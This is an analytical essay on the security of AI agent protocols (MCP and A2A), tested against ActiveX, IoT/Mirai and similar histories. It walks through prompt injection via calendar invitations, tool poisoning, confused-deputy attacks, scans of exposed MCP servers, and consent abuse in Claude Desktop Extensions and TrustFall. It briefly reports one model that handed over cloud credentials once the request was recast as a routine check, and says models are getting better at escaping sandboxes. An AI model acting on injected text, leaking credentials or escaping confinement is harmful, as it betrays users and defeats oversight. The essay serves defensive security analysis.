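# Historical Analogies for the Security of AI Agent Protocols: ActiveX, Email, npm, OAuth Apps and the Internet of Things

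## What agent protocols connect, and how a comparison with the past can be tested

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools. Agent protocols are published rules for how an agent finds and calls those tools and passes work to other agents. The two main ones are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects one agent to another.

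As both spread from 2025 on, commentators compared them with earlier technologies that engineers connected first and secured later. The usual precedents are the Internet of Things (household devices connected to the internet), ActiveX (Microsoft's system for running downloaded programs inside web pages), the npm catalogue of JavaScript packages, apps that use the OAuth standard to act in a user's account, and email. These comparisons are appealing because most of what happened to those technologies is on record. How useful they are depends on where a stranger's text or code can get into an agent's work.

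### Origins and governance

A language model on its own cannot read a calendar or send an email. It needs software to carry requests to the service and return the answers. Before the Model Context Protocol (MCP), developers often wrote this software anew for each pairing of assistant and service. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (25 November 2024) presented MCP as a solution to this duplicated work. Connecting ten assistants to fifty services takes five hundred connectors if developers build each pairing separately, but only sixty implementations if everyone follows one standard. Anthropic's David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created the protocol, and the company released it with ready-made connections to Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and a few other systems.

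Google launched A2A in April 2025 to address the same problem between agents. Companies were running agents from several vendors, and according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), engineers in finance and supply chains had to write new code for every pair of agents that needed to hand work to each other. Under A2A, each agent publishes an agent card, a file that lists its abilities and its network address. An agent with work to hand over checks this card first. Since version 1.0, released in March 2026, a cryptographic signature on the card can prove who issued it, but not that its contents are true.

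Each protocol began inside a single company, and both now belong to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. Google donated A2A on 23 June 2025, and *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation* (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025) lists Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow as partners in the new project. On 9 December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. A2A moved there from the Linux Foundation's general portfolio on 17 August 2026 (Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026), and on 22 October the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) counted both protocols among its ten projects.

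The foundation governs its projects in a somewhat limited sense. Its board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while each project's maintainers make the technical decisions (Model Context Protocol, 2025). So the maintainers, not the foundation, decide whether to make a security change to MCP. The two lead maintainers are Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, whom the projects' 2026 publications identify as Anthropic staff. A wider group of core maintainers, including an OpenAI engineer, helps decide which proposals go into a release. In November 2026, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) put releases on a six-month schedule, with the next due on 30 March 2027. Anyone can write a server, which is a program that offers tools to agents, and approving individual servers is not among the board's listed duties.

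The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) reported more than 10,000 published MCP servers at its launch, when the protocol's software kits had about 97 million downloads a month. By July 2026, monthly downloads were close to half a billion. Automated builds inflate these counts, so they are only a loose measure of real use, but use is clearly growing.

Interest in MCP has been less steady than the totals suggest. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes often about agent security, recalled in *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)* (2026) that interest fell once developers noticed that an agent with a command line could do most of what MCP did, and more flexibly. He came back to the protocol in 2026 partly because MCP tools are easier to audit and control than an open command line. An agent can therefore be dangerous without any protocol, and some of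 the harm that commentators blame on MCP would occur without it.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user has connected an assistant to two MCP servers, one for calendar and one for mail. The calendar server is a program the user downloaded, and it runs on the user's laptop. The mail server runs on the mail company's machines, and the assistant reaches it over the network. The user asks the assistant to email a reminder with the room number to everyone at Thursday's planning meeting.

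The Model Context Protocol (2026) project's architecture overview and the specification's *Tools* page (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describe the exchange in the version of 28 July 2026. Older accounts begin with a handshake that starts a session, but the maintainers removed both the handshake and the session in that version, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) team's release announcement.

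1. The assistant application starts one client for each server, a client being the component that handles the protocol's messages. The user signs in to the mail company, which issues an OAuth token: a credential that lets one application act in another on the user's behalf, within stated permissions. *Entry point: the server program.* Whoever wrote the calendar server, or altered it before the user downloaded it, now has code running on the laptop. Unless a sandbox (an enclosure that limits what a program can reach) surrounds it, that code can open most of the files the user can open. The mail server puts no code on the laptop, but if the user had chosen some third party's mail server instead, that party would hold a working key to the mailbox.

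2. Each client asks its server for a list of tools. The calendar server returns one called `list_events`, the mail server returns `search_mail` and `send_mail`. With every tool comes a tool description, the text that tells the model what the tool does and how to call it. The application merges the lists and places them in the context window, the single stream of text that the model reads. *Entry point: the tool descriptions.* The server's author writes them in ordinary prose, and the model typically reads them before it has called anything. They can also change. A server may revise its list at any time, and an application that subscribes to such changes fetches the new text by itself, so the wording that a careful user checked on the day of installation may be gone a month later.

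3. The user's request joins the descriptions in the context window. No outsider has a hand in this step, unless the user pastes in text from somewhere else.

4. The model writes a tool call, consisting of the name `list_events` and Thursday's date. So far this is only text. The application intercepts it and sends it to the calendar server, which runs its code. Before sending, the application can stop and ask the user. Under the specification a human "SHOULD" always be able to refuse a call, and in documents of this type "SHOULD" marks a strong recommendation that a developer may set aside for good reason, where "MUST" marks a duty.

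5. The calendar server returns Thursday's events, with the title, room and guest list of each and whatever the organiser typed into the description field. All of it goes into the same context window. *Entry point: the tool results.* Anyone whose invitation lands in the calendar has written text that the model now reads. The calendar server may be honest and free of bugs. The outsider needs no access to the laptop and need never have heard of MCP.

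6. The model writes a `send_mail` call with addresses, a subject and a body, composed from everything in the window. The mail server sends the message and returns a confirmation, which also enters the window. This is the step at which information leaves. Had the task required `search_mail` beforehand, everybody who ever wrote to the user would have had the same opening as the meeting's organiser.

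Applications mark which passages came from the user and which from a tool. But the marks are part of the text, and models are trained to treat the passages differently but don't always do so. A2A adds more entry points of the same sort. If the assistant passed the room booking to a conference centre's agent, that agent's card and its replies, both written by strangers, could end up in the assistant's context window.

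### Prompt injection, tool poisoning and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were an instruction. In the example, the description of Thursday's meeting contains a sentence asking the assistant to do something the user never wanted, and the assistant does it. According to a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, models follow instructions in content and cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from those an attacker has placed in a web page, an email or a calendar event. People disagree about whether this can be fixed permanently, and much of the argument over the precedents depends on the answer.

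The same post cited a demonstration close to the example here, in which researchers combined a malicious Google Calendar event, an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. The code-running tool did the serious damage, and the post conceded that any agent with an unrestricted command line is equally exposed, however it got that access. MCP makes such a chain easy to put together. The danger comes from combining tools from several servers, which users do within a single session.

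Willison calls the worst combination of capabilities the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. The calendar-and-mail assistant has all three, since the mailbox is private, strangers can write invitations, and `send_mail` can reach anyone. An inspector who examined the calendar server and the mail server separately could reasonably approve both.

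Tool poisoning is prompt injection placed in a tool description. The attacker is the server's author or someone who has tampered with the server, and the text reaches the model even if no stranger sends an invitation. Because all descriptions share one context window, a sentence in the calendar server's description can affect how the model uses the mail tools. If the server already runs unconfined on the laptop, tool poisoning adds fairly little, since the server's author could do harm directly. It matters more when the malicious server is remote or sandboxed, because its description can still influence a model that has access to the mailbox, which the server's own code cannot reach.

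Labels offer limited protection against this. MCP lets a server declare that a tool only reads data, or that it may destroy some, and applications can use the declaration to decide when to ask for confirmation. MCP sensibly treats a tool with no label as potentially destructive. But a dishonest server can attach a false label, so the specification requires applications to distrust labels from untrusted servers. According to the March post, most applications in practice treat every installed server as trusted.

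A confused deputy is a program with privileges that is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. Agentic AI Secured, a site on agent security, traces the term to a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. The assistant in the example is a confused deputy because it has permission to read and send the user's mail, and the stranger who wrote the invitation uses it to get the assistant to do so without having that permission.

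MCP literature often uses the term more narrowly, for servers. The Model Context Protocol project's security guide applies it to proxy servers, which stand between an agent and another service, and a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation applies it to any tool server that uses its own credentials on behalf of many callers. The usual remedy for these servers is to check on every call whether the caller owns the thing requested. That check would not help in the calendar example, because the mail server would find that the caller is the user's own assistant, with the user's own valid token, and send the mail.

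### Four questions for every precedent

Engineers have connected many technologies first and secured them later, so that similarity alone predicts very little about agents. A commentator who picks a precedent after the trouble has started can also pick the one that fits. Four questions make a comparison easier to test.

1. Which features do the two technologies share? A useful answer points to a particular step in the calendar-and-mail example. The history of npm bears on how the calendar program reached the laptop, and hardly at all on an invitation from a stranger.

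2. What does the precedent predict that somebody could check? "There will be incidents" is no test, since all popular software has them. A prediction earns credit if it picks out a type of attack, the order in which attacks appear, or the repair that ends them, and if its author made it before the event.

3. What has happened since? Here a researcher's demonstration, a published flaw and an attack with victims deserve different weights. A demonstration proves that an attack is possible and leaves open whether anyone will find it worth the trouble.

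4. What differs, and does the difference touch the prediction? Agents act on natural language, which none of the precedents did. That changes a great deal at the step where the invitation enters the context window. It changes almost nothing about a malicious calendar program, which would be just as dangerous on a laptop with no language model at all.

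## April 2025: the comparison with insecure Internet-of-Things devices

"The S in IoT stands for security" is an old programmers' joke, since the abbreviation for Internet of Things has no S. Romeo reports in *How to put the S (for security) into your IoT development* having seen people on Twitter credit the joke to Tim Kadlec. In April 2025 a blogger writing as Elena Cross applied it to the Model Context Protocol.

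Cross's *The "S" in MCP Stands for Security* listed four ways to attack an agent through MCP. One was command injection. If a server pastes text from a tool call into a command line without checking it, an attacker can add a semicolon and a second command to run code on the machine. Cross gave a figure only for this attack, citing the security company Equixly, which had found unsafe calls of this kind in over 43% of the servers it tested. The other three attacks came from the security company Invariant Labs: tool poisoning, servers that change their tool descriptions after the user has approved them, and servers that interfere with calls meant for another server.

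Cross also complained that MCP had no authentication standard, but this complaint was already out of date. The specification's revision of 26 March 2025 had introduced OAuth for servers that agents reach over a network, according to *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Authentication was still optional, though, and many operators left it off.

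On the programmers' forum Hacker News, the discussion of *The “S” in MCP Stands for Security* soon turned to its author. One reader noticed that the account was new that day, had no earlier articles and used a profile picture that looked computer-generated. Another suspected that the post was paid marketing for ScanMCP.com, timed to profit from Invariant Labs' research. Nobody proved either suspicion, but the post does recommend ScanMCP.com, which Cross describes as a scanner still to be built. One of the Invariant Labs researchers objected in the discussion that the real problem was prompt injection.

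Even so, the joke was still around on 1 April 2026, when Sam Morrow, who leads development of GitHub's MCP server, held a three-hour workshop at MCP Dev Summit North America on whether the "running joke" was reasonable.

Cross mentions the Internet of Things only in the title and makes no testable prediction about MCP. Later versions of the comparison are often just as vague. *AI Agent Security Is Doing the Deploy-First Thing Again* lists connected devices alongside cloud storage, mobile apps, containers and APIs as technologies that companies deployed first and secured later. Looking at what happened to the devices helps in making a usable prediction.

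### Default passwords, Mirai and the laws that followed

Mirai was malicious software that turned cameras, video recorders and home routers into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines under one operator's control. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, tracks it from August 2016 to February 2017. An infected device searched random internet addresses for Telnet, an old protocol for remote login. When it found a device that used Telnet, it tried ten username and password pairs from a list of 62, many of them factory settings that owners had never changed. If a pair worked, a separate program logged in and installed Mirai.

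Mirai infected about 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours and 200,000 to 300,000 by September using only default passwords. It reached its peak of 600,000 only at the end of November, after a variant started exploiting a flaw in the remote management of home routers.

On 21 October 2016, a Mirai botnet flooded Dyn, a company that translated website names into network addresses for its customers. The attack disrupted access to Amazon, GitHub, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter. In *Lessons From the Dyn DDoS Attack*, on the blog Schneier on Security, the security writer Bruce Schneier put the number of attacking devices in the millions, but measurements suggest far fewer. Dyn gave Antonakakis and colleagues about 107,000 attacking addresses, 71% of which they had seen scanning as Mirai-infected devices do. The attacker was probably targeting gaming services such as PlayStation's, with Dyn's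 other customers as collateral damage.

Several governments have forced manufacturers to secure their devices, which Schneier thought unlikely, but they acted slowly. California passed SB 327 in 2018, and it took effect in January 2020. If a device allows logins from outside the home network, it meets the law's standard when each unit has its own password or the owner must set a new one before first use. The United Kingdom passed its Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in 2022. *The teeth of the UK's IoT security legislation* (2023) described the draft of the detailed rules as long awaited. The rules, which took effect in April 2024, ban universal default passwords and require manufacturers to publish a contact for reporting flaws and to state how long they will supply security updates. The European Union adopted its Cyber Resilience Act in 2024, and most of its duties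 start in December 2027, eleven years after the attack on Dyn. The law also covers software, so some commercial MCP servers may fall under it.

### What scans of MCP servers found

If MCP follows this history, many operators will put servers online without authentication, strangers will find them by mass scanning, and owners will be slow to fix them. This prediction applies to remote servers, because a scanner can't reach a server that runs on the user's laptop and communicates only with the application that started it. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) explicitly compares open MCP servers to Mirai's devices, but Padilla made the comparison after scanning the servers, so it counts for little as a forecast.

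Scanners find MCP servers by sending the protocol's opening message to an address and checking the form of the reply. They can then request the server's list of tools. If the server returns the list without requiring a login, anyone who can reach it can see what tools it offers, though it may still refuse to run them.

Goldberg used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to make an early count for the security company Knostic in *Exposing the Unseen*. Anvilogic's *No Auth, No Control* (2025) reported the results at the end of August. In December, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported a similar scan by the risk-management company Bitsight.

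Later scans were larger or more thorough. For *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026), the internet-scanning company Censys built its own probe and started collecting data on 24 April 2026. Zhou and colleagues took 28,715 candidate addresses from Shodan and a similar engine, FOFA, and kept those that completed a valid MCP handshake. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one mistake. Padilla combined eleven sources, including software catalogues and certificate records, and repeated the search four times in July. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* covers servers in companies' cloud environments. About one in six of the environments that used MCP exposed at least one server.

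| Scan | Date | Servers found | Open without credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg | By August 2025 | 1,862 | All 119 checked by hand listed their tools |
| Bitsight, via SiliconANGLE | December 2025 | Roughly 1,000 | All, since the figure covers only open servers |
| Censys | 28 April 2026 | 12,520 (over 21,000 by 6 May) | All, since the probe counts only servers that answer strangers |
| Zhou and colleagues | Published May 2026 | 7,973 | 40.55% |
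| Padilla | 21 July 2026 | 464 | 106, or 23% |
| Wiz | Undated | Not given | About 70% list their tools; about 42% return real data |

The last column can't be read as a trend. Scans that report only open servers can't show what share of all servers are open, and Goldberg's sample may have the same bias. Zhou and colleagues provide the most useful figures because they also counted servers that require a login. They found that 30% used OAuth and 29% used a fixed token or key. Padilla's headline figure of 91.8% is much higher, but it is the share of tested servers without OAuth, some of which require a key or token instead. Censys' total jumped within eight days partly because a new scanner was still expanding its coverage of the internet.

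Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled at random were tests and demonstrations. But one was a company's internal customer database, where anyone who connected could query over 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses. Censys found about 90 servers with tools called `run_command`, `shell_exec` or something similar, but did not try to run the tools. The most alarming server in Censys's data was full of what looked like a company's production passwords and keys, but it was probably a honeypot, a decoy set up to attract attackers.

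Wiz went further and ran some of the read-only tools. One server returned a named person's retirement-account balance without requiring a login. About 10% of the exposed servers led to a sensitive system, and some belonged to Fortune 500 companies. Wiz sells cloud security and doesn't say how many servers it examined, so its percentages are hard to evaluate, but the individual cases are serious.

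In *Same Name, Different Server (2026)*, a census of 14,353 servers, network exposure without authentication was the most frequent finding, at 6.83% of servers after correction for false alarms. The census detected no tool poisoning, one of the newer attacks in Cross's post. Padilla's automated tests flagged 47 of 414 servers for it, but they rely on heuristics that Padilla has not yet checked against a labelled set. On this evidence, the older fault is more widespread, as the IoT comparison would suggest.

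Attackers are also scanning for AI systems. A honeypot diary from the SANS Internet Storm Center describes repeated probes for language models that people had put online without a login. The probes were for model servers rather than MCP servers, but searching for MCP servers works in much the same way. None of the scans in the table reports a botnet made of MCP servers.

Researchers have largely not tested whether owners are slow to fix their servers. Padilla rechecked the same servers, but over only nine days. Of the 464 found on 21 July, 193 were gone three days later, probably mostly because they were temporary deployments. Only 9 of the 41 rated critical had gone. Padilla concludes that the most dangerous servers last longest, which is plausible, but three days is a short time to allow for a repair. Some developers Padilla notified fixed their servers within 24 hours, while others did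 not reply for weeks.

The age of the software is no better guide. According to Wiz, nearly all the exposed servers still use the first version of the protocol, from November 2024, but Censys found 89.4% using the March 2025 version. A server that supports several versions normally accepts the one the caller proposes, so each company's result may partly reflect the version its scanner proposed.

### Who can fix a server, and who has a reason to

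In *Security Economics of the Internet of Things*, posted eleven days before the attack on Dyn, Schneier argued that most of the devices could not be patched and that the only way to update a home router was to throw it away and buy a new one. Several readers replied that their routers accepted updates, and later events partly supported them. Deutsche Telekom patched its customers' routers soon after the November attack, and infections fell. But many cheap devices had no comparable company to update them.

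An MCP server is easier to fix than an insecure IoT device because its operator can add a login and redeploy it, or shut it down, without needing access to devices in people's homes. This works only if someone still maintains the server, and Padilla found publicly deployed servers whose developers had abandoned the code.

When owners do nothing, network operators can sometimes step in. Ten networks held 44.3% of Mirai's infections at the time of the September attacks. One of them, Telefónica Colombia, had 98.5% fewer infections by February, which Antonakakis and colleagues take as a sign that some operators had acted. Exposed MCP servers are about as concentrated, with 41% on the eight largest networks in Censys' data, two of which are Amazon's. A few hosting companies could therefore warn a large share of the owners, and Padilla recommends that they scan for open servers that offer command-line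 access.

Schneier's main argument was that neither the owners nor the manufacturers of insecure devices had an incentive to fix them. A hijacked camera still worked for its owner, who had never heard of the victim. The manufacturer had already been paid and was selling newer models. Economists call this an externality, because the harm fell on people who had no part in the purchase. Schneier concluded that the market could not correct it and that governments had to.

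This only partly applies to MCP. A company that leaves its database open through an MCP server exposes its own records and systems, so it has a much stronger reason to fix the problem than the camera's owner had. But some of the harm falls on the people in those records, such as the customers in the database that Zhou and colleagues found, who had no say in how the company set up its server. If an attacker used a server's command line to attack others, the externality would be the same as with the cameras.

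The larger obstacle may be that owners who would gladly fix the problem don't know about it. An open server is often a confused deputy, using its own stored password for every caller. Wiz points out that a stranger's request then looks almost the same as a legitimate one, with no failed login to set off an alarm.

The default setting therefore matters, as it did for the devices. According to Padilla, MCP's development tools are to blame because they produce a network server with no login unless the developer adds one. Padilla recommends turning authentication on by default, which would do roughly what the bans on shared passwords did. The protocol's maintainers could start on this without waiting for legislation, but it would not protect servers already online.

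Mirai ran code on every device it infected, and many MCP servers don't let strangers run code. This contradicts Padilla's further argument that an open MCP server is worse than a Mirai device because it lets a stranger run code. The new risk is that some servers pass requests to a language model with access to a command line, which a stranger can persuade the model to misuse. One such model refused when Wiz asked for the server's cloud credentials, but handed them over when Wiz described the same request as a routine check.

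A login would have kept Wiz out of that server, though it would not keep a stranger's invitation out of the calendar.

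## May 2025: the comparison with ActiveX, browser plug-ins and Windows 95

On 19 May 2025, at its Build developer conference, Microsoft announced that it would build MCP support into Windows 11. Windows would keep a registry of the MCP servers on a computer, and agents would use these servers to work with files, windows and other programs. Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) warned that prompt injection, which might leak some data in a simple chat program, could let an attacker run code on the machine if the program was connected to MCP.

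*MCP will be built into Windows to make an 'agentic OS'*, an article on the technology site DevClass, compared parts of Microsoft's plan to the Component Object Model (COM). COM dates from the early 1990s and lets one Windows program operate another. For example, a program can have Excel fill in a spreadsheet and draw a chart, which is close to what Microsoft wanted agents to do. DevClass added that COM had a long history of security problems, most notably with ActiveX in Internet Explorer and OLE Automation in Office, both of which attackers widely abused.

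DevClass gave the comparison only a few sentences. Den Delimarsky, now one of MCP's two lead maintainers, made a similar one at greater length in *Old Security Rakes In New MCP Yards*, on den.dev. Delimarsky treated a local MCP server as ordinary downloaded software, which can steal files without prompt injection, and expected users to repeat the mistakes of 2001 by clicking through whatever prompt appeared. Delimarsky's example is a student with a report due in two days who finds an MCP server advertised as able to summarise a 900-page book. When Windows warns about the unknown program, the student clicks "Run Anyway".

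Later in 2025, Steve Newman compared AI agents to Windows 95 in *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security*, on the blog Second Thoughts. Any program on Windows 95 could change any data on the computer, because thousands of older applications depended on that freedom. Microsoft and the antivirus companies could only block one trick at a time. When they started checking whether program files had grown, for example, the Chernobyl virus hid its code in unused gaps inside the files. Newman thinks AI agents are insecure because, like Windows 95, they are built to do almost anything.

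ActiveX had both kinds of problem that Delimarsky and Newman warned about. In the calendar-and-mail example, Delimarsky's warning applies to the calendar program on the user's laptop, while Newman's applies mainly to the stranger's invitation.

### How ActiveX worked and how it ended

Microsoft brought COM to the web in 1996 with Internet Explorer 3. A web page could request an ActiveX control, a component made of native machine code like any other Windows program. If the computer didn't have the control, the browser downloaded it and checked for a digital signature. A valid signature identified the publisher and showed that nobody had altered the code since it was signed. The browser displayed the publisher's name and prompted the user to allow or refuse installation. Once allowed, the control could do anything the user could do, and Windows 95 did not restrict what the user could do. The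 dialog also had a checkbox to trust everything from that publisher in future.

COM connected programs already on the computer, whereas ActiveX let any web page supply a new one. MCP has also outgrown its original purpose. Its designers meant it to connect Claude's desktop app to local files and simple tools, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world* (2025).

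In 1996 Fred McLain, a programmer from the Seattle area, showed that a signed control could still be harmful. He wrote a control called Internet Exploder, which counted down for ten seconds and then shut down Windows 95, and signed it with an ordinary certificate from VeriSign. The signature was valid and the name on it was correct. VeriSign revoked the certificate because McLain had broken a pledge not to distribute harmful code. Revocation could discourage people from signing harmful controls under their own names, but it did not protect users who had already agreed to run one.

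In early 1997 the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, demonstrated a more worrying ActiveX control on television. It looked for the personal-finance program Quicken on the user's computer and added a bank transfer to the pending payments. The user would authorise the transfer along with the next batch of real bills. The control was apparently unsigned, so a cautious user might have refused it. But a signature would only have added a name to the prompt, and nothing in Windows or the browser stopped a signed or unsigned control from tampering with Quicken.

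Controls that were not malicious could be dangerous too. Once a control was on the computer, other web pages could use it if its author had marked it as "safe for scripting", and the browser did not check whether it was. In 1999 Microsoft had to fix two of its own controls that were wrongly marked as safe, and a worm called Kak used one of them to spread to people who had only viewed an email. This resembles the calendar example more closely than Exploder does, because the software was not malicious and the harm came from a stranger's text. MCP's labels for read-only tools have the same weakness when an application trusts the server's labels without checking them.

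Microsoft's main remedy for individual controls was the kill bit, a Windows setting that stops Internet Explorer from loading a particular control. Microsoft distributed kill bits with security updates for years, but they worked only against controls it already knew to be dangerous.

The lasting fix was to replace the technology. Chrome's extensions, introduced in 2010, run inside the browser's sandbox and must declare the permissions they need. Firefox dropped its older, far more powerful add-ons in 2017. Browser makers also stopped supporting plug-ins. Microsoft's Edge launched in 2015 without ActiveX, Chrome removed the old plug-in interface the same year, and Adobe ended support for Flash at the end of 2020. ActiveX survived longer in Office, which by default asked the user before running a control. Microsoft started turning it off by default in Microsoft 365 in April 2025, a month before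 it announced MCP for Windows.

Sandboxes did not always stop attackers, and the ones that lasted were those their makers kept repairing. Java applets, small programs in web pages, had a sandbox from the start, but attackers kept finding ways out of it. In January 2013 the US Department of Homeland Security advised people to disable Java in their browsers.

The history suggests that signatures and prompts will not prevent serious harm from MCP servers, while confining the programs will limit it. Delimarsky deserves some credit for predicting in the post that prompts would fail, noting that signed code can still do bad things, and recommending that unknown servers be run in a sandbox. Delimarsky also called prompts a necessary safeguard, so the claim is only that they are not enough on their own.

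### MCP on Windows: the plan and the product

Microsoft's plan of May 2025 included all three kinds of protection. Developers would have to sign their servers and declare the privileges they needed. Users would have to approve each combination of application and tool. Windows would isolate the servers, and all traffic between them and the agent would pass through a proxy that could enforce rules and keep a log.

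Signing was also meant to let Microsoft revoke harmful servers. Like kill bits, revocation helps only after somebody has identified the harmful software. Microsoft also planned to stop servers from changing their tools' definitions while running, and expected its requirements to prevent tool poisoning. Fixed definitions would prevent later changes, but a description that was malicious from the beginning would get through unless Microsoft's security testing caught it.

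Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) gave more detail in October. Agents would have accounts separate from the user's and could work in their own contained desktop. Microsoft promised to treat the isolation of this workspace as a security boundary and to fix flaws in it as it fixes other vulnerabilities. But the containment was fairly loose at first. In the preview, Microsoft's own agent could, without further authorisation, open common folders such as Documents, Downloads and Pictures, where many people keep their most private files.

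The public preview of MCP on Windows arrived on 18 November. According to Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025), all features were off until the user turned them on. The registry offered agents only servers that met Microsoft's requirements, and by default these ran in a contained environment under an agent's account. Windows asked for consent the first time an agent wanted sensitive information, such as the user's files. Asking once tires users less than asking every time, but the first approval also covers later requests they might have refused.

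Researchers at the security company Origin took the preview apart and published the results in *ODR* (2026). They confirmed that the main protection was in place. Agents had to go through the proxy, and a registered server ran under a separate user account, so it could not open the real user's files without permission. They also found that two new, undocumented COM interfaces governed access to the servers, so the plan DevClass had called reminiscent of COM partly ran on COM itself.

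Origin also pointed out a large gap. Developers did not have to register their servers with Windows, and servers that users installed directly could not run in the contained environment. Someone who followed the instructions on a server's web page could still end up running an ordinary program under their own account. Microsoft's documentation describes containment as the default, but this applies only to servers in the registry.

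In June 2026 Microsoft extended confinement beyond MCP servers. *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced Microsoft Execution Containers, which let developers specify the files and network addresses an agent or its code may reach, with Windows enforcing the limits. The lightest version confines a single process, which suits a coding agent that has to respond quickly. Another gives the agent a separate session with its own account, so that it cannot read the user's clipboard or interfere with the user's screen. Microsoft was also planning small virtual machines for riskier work, because research had shown that language models were getting better at escaping from sandboxes, something the programs in the ActiveX story could not attempt on their own initiative.

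The containers became generally available in October 2026. According to Millward (2026), in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, the agent does not control the containers' rules, so neither the agent nor code it has written can grant itself more access. OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and the open-source agent OpenClaw already supported the containers, and support in Anthropic's Claude Code was still to come.

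Microsoft has clearly moved towards confinement, which suggests that it learned from ActiveX. This does not prove that the containers work, and Microsoft has not published figures on attacks they have stopped. The containers are also optional for developers. Browser makers ensured that developers used the safer kind of extension by removing the unsafe kind, and Microsoft has not done the equivalent for MCP servers on Windows.

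### Claude Desktop Extensions and the limits of consent

On 9 February 2026 the browser-security company LayerX published a good test of the comparison in *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*. The extensions are MCP servers that Anthropic distributes as packages for its Claude desktop application. Users install them with one click, much like browser extensions. But LayerX found that they ran with full access to the system and without a sandbox, whereas Chrome extensions run in the browser's sandbox. According to Briefly's *Claude add-on turns Google Calendar into malware courier*, marketing for the Claude extensions had described them as sandboxed.

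LayerX's attack, like the demonstration cited on the MCP blog, went from a Google Calendar event to a tool that runs code, in this case an extension called Desktop Commander. The researchers had only asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it". LayerX gave the flaw 10 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale for software flaws, and estimated that it affected 50 extensions and more than 10,000 active users.

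Anthropic declined to fix it. The company told Infosecurity Magazine (*New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*) that the attack works only if the user has deliberately installed these tools and "granted permission to run them without prompts". It advised users to be as careful with MCP servers as with any other third-party software.

Geordie AI's *Claude Desktop Extensions RCE Vulnerability* partly supports Anthropic's position. Geordie AI, which sells security for AI agents, pointed out that Claude's desktop application cannot run code when first installed. The user has to connect a calendar, separately install a tool like Desktop Commander, grant permissions to both and then ask Claude to act on the calendar's contents. Geordie AI thought a score of 7.6 to 8.0 was more realistic. This is a fair correction to the headline, and LayerX's figure of 10,000 users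 doesn't show how many had the dangerous combination.

Still, the finding supports the prediction fairly well. Signatures would not have stopped the attack, because the calendar connection and Desktop Commander were both working as intended. The user's consent did not stop it either. LayerX complained that no prompt appeared during the attack, and Anthropic answered that the user had switched the prompts off. Ticking ActiveX's box for trusting a publisher likewise switched off later prompts. In both cases the user gives permission once, in general terms, and cannot foresee what it will later cover.

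The experts whom CSO Online interviewed for *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026) disagreed about whether the vulnerability could have been avoided. Roy Ben Alta, a former director of AI at Meta, argued that the whole purpose of an agent is to chain actions together, and that companies should control which extensions their staff use. Frank Dickson of the research firm IDC thought the problem was avoidable and blamed a young company moving into an area it did not understand. Rock Lambros, who runs the security company RockCyber, pointed out that Anthropic had already built a sandbox for Claude Code, so it could hardly say that agents have to work without one.

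A sandbox that restricted Desktop Commander to one project folder would probably have limited the damage by confining the attacker's code to that folder. Geordie AI recommends running the whole application in a virtual machine for this reason, but warns that an attacker could still misuse the connected calendar and email accounts, which are outside the machine.

Some critics also wanted more confirmation prompts. Lambros objected to the lack of a confirmation step between the calendar and the tool that runs code. LayerX's Roy Paz told CSO Online that Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet all ask before going beyond the user's instructions, while Claude's extensions did not. Such prompts had served ActiveX's users badly. *Windsurf MCP Integration*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, acknowledges that users who see many prompts learn to click "approve" and eventually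 let some actions run automatically, but still considers human approval of the most consequential actions the best defence available against prompt injection.

In May 2026, Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, by Rony Utevsky, showed more clearly how much a single approval can cover. When a developer opens a folder of code, Claude Code asks whether they trust it. Anthropic treats the answer "Yes, I trust this folder" as consent to the project's entire configuration, so whoever prepared the folder could use that consent to run code on the developer's computer. The command-line agents from Google, Cursor and GitHub had the same weakness. The attack needed no click on automated build systems, where nobody is present to answer. Anthropic again considered the problem outside its threat model, the set of attacks it undertakes to prevent.

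It is hard to say how often prompts fail in practice. LayerX and Adversa AI showed what becomes possible after a user agrees, but they did not show how many users agree without thinking. Still, a prompt can only help if the user has enough information to refuse, and "do you trust this folder?" gives the user about as much information as a publisher's name did in 1996.

### Locally launched servers and the comparison with remote procedure calls

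The assistant normally starts the calendar server on the laptop by running a command stored in a settings file. In April 2026 OX Security, which sells software-security tools, argued in *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* that this was a critical flaw at the core of MCP. The official MCP development kits run whatever command they receive. If the command starts something other than an MCP server, the application reports an error, but only after the command has run. Anyone who can change the setting can therefore run code on the machine.

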